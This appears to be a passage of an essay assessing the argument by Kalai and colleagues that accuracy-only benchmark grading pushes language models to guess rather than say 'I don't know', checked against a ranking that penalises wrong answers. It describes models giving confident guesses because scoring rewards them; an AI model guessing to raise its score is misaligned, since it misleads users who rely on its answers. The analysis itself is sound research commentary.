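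Artificial Analysis (2025) made much the same argument about incentives when it introduced its penalty for wrong answers, and found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The benchmark that uses this penalty is now one of nine that make up the firm's main ranking of models. This allows a rough test of the argument, because if scores affect behaviour, guessing should have become rarer since then. It did in GPT-6 Astra, and the Gemini 4 models guess very little. But GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than its predecessor did, and still rose to second place in the ranking.

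Kalai and colleagues could reply that one test can't outweigh many others. They compare hallucination with a chatbot's overuse of the opener "Certainly". A single test can correct that habit because dropping the word doesn't lower any other score, whereas declining to answer lowers every score based on accuracy. This is a fair point, but it makes their account hard to refute with public rankings, since any rise in guessing can be blamed on the tests that haven't changed.

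Grading answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" is also crude, and Kalai and colleagues concede that these categories don't cover everything useful a model can say. "Sometime in autumn" would have been a true answer to the question about Kalai's birthday, but a model has no reason to give it if the grader accepts only an exact date. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the problem either, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.
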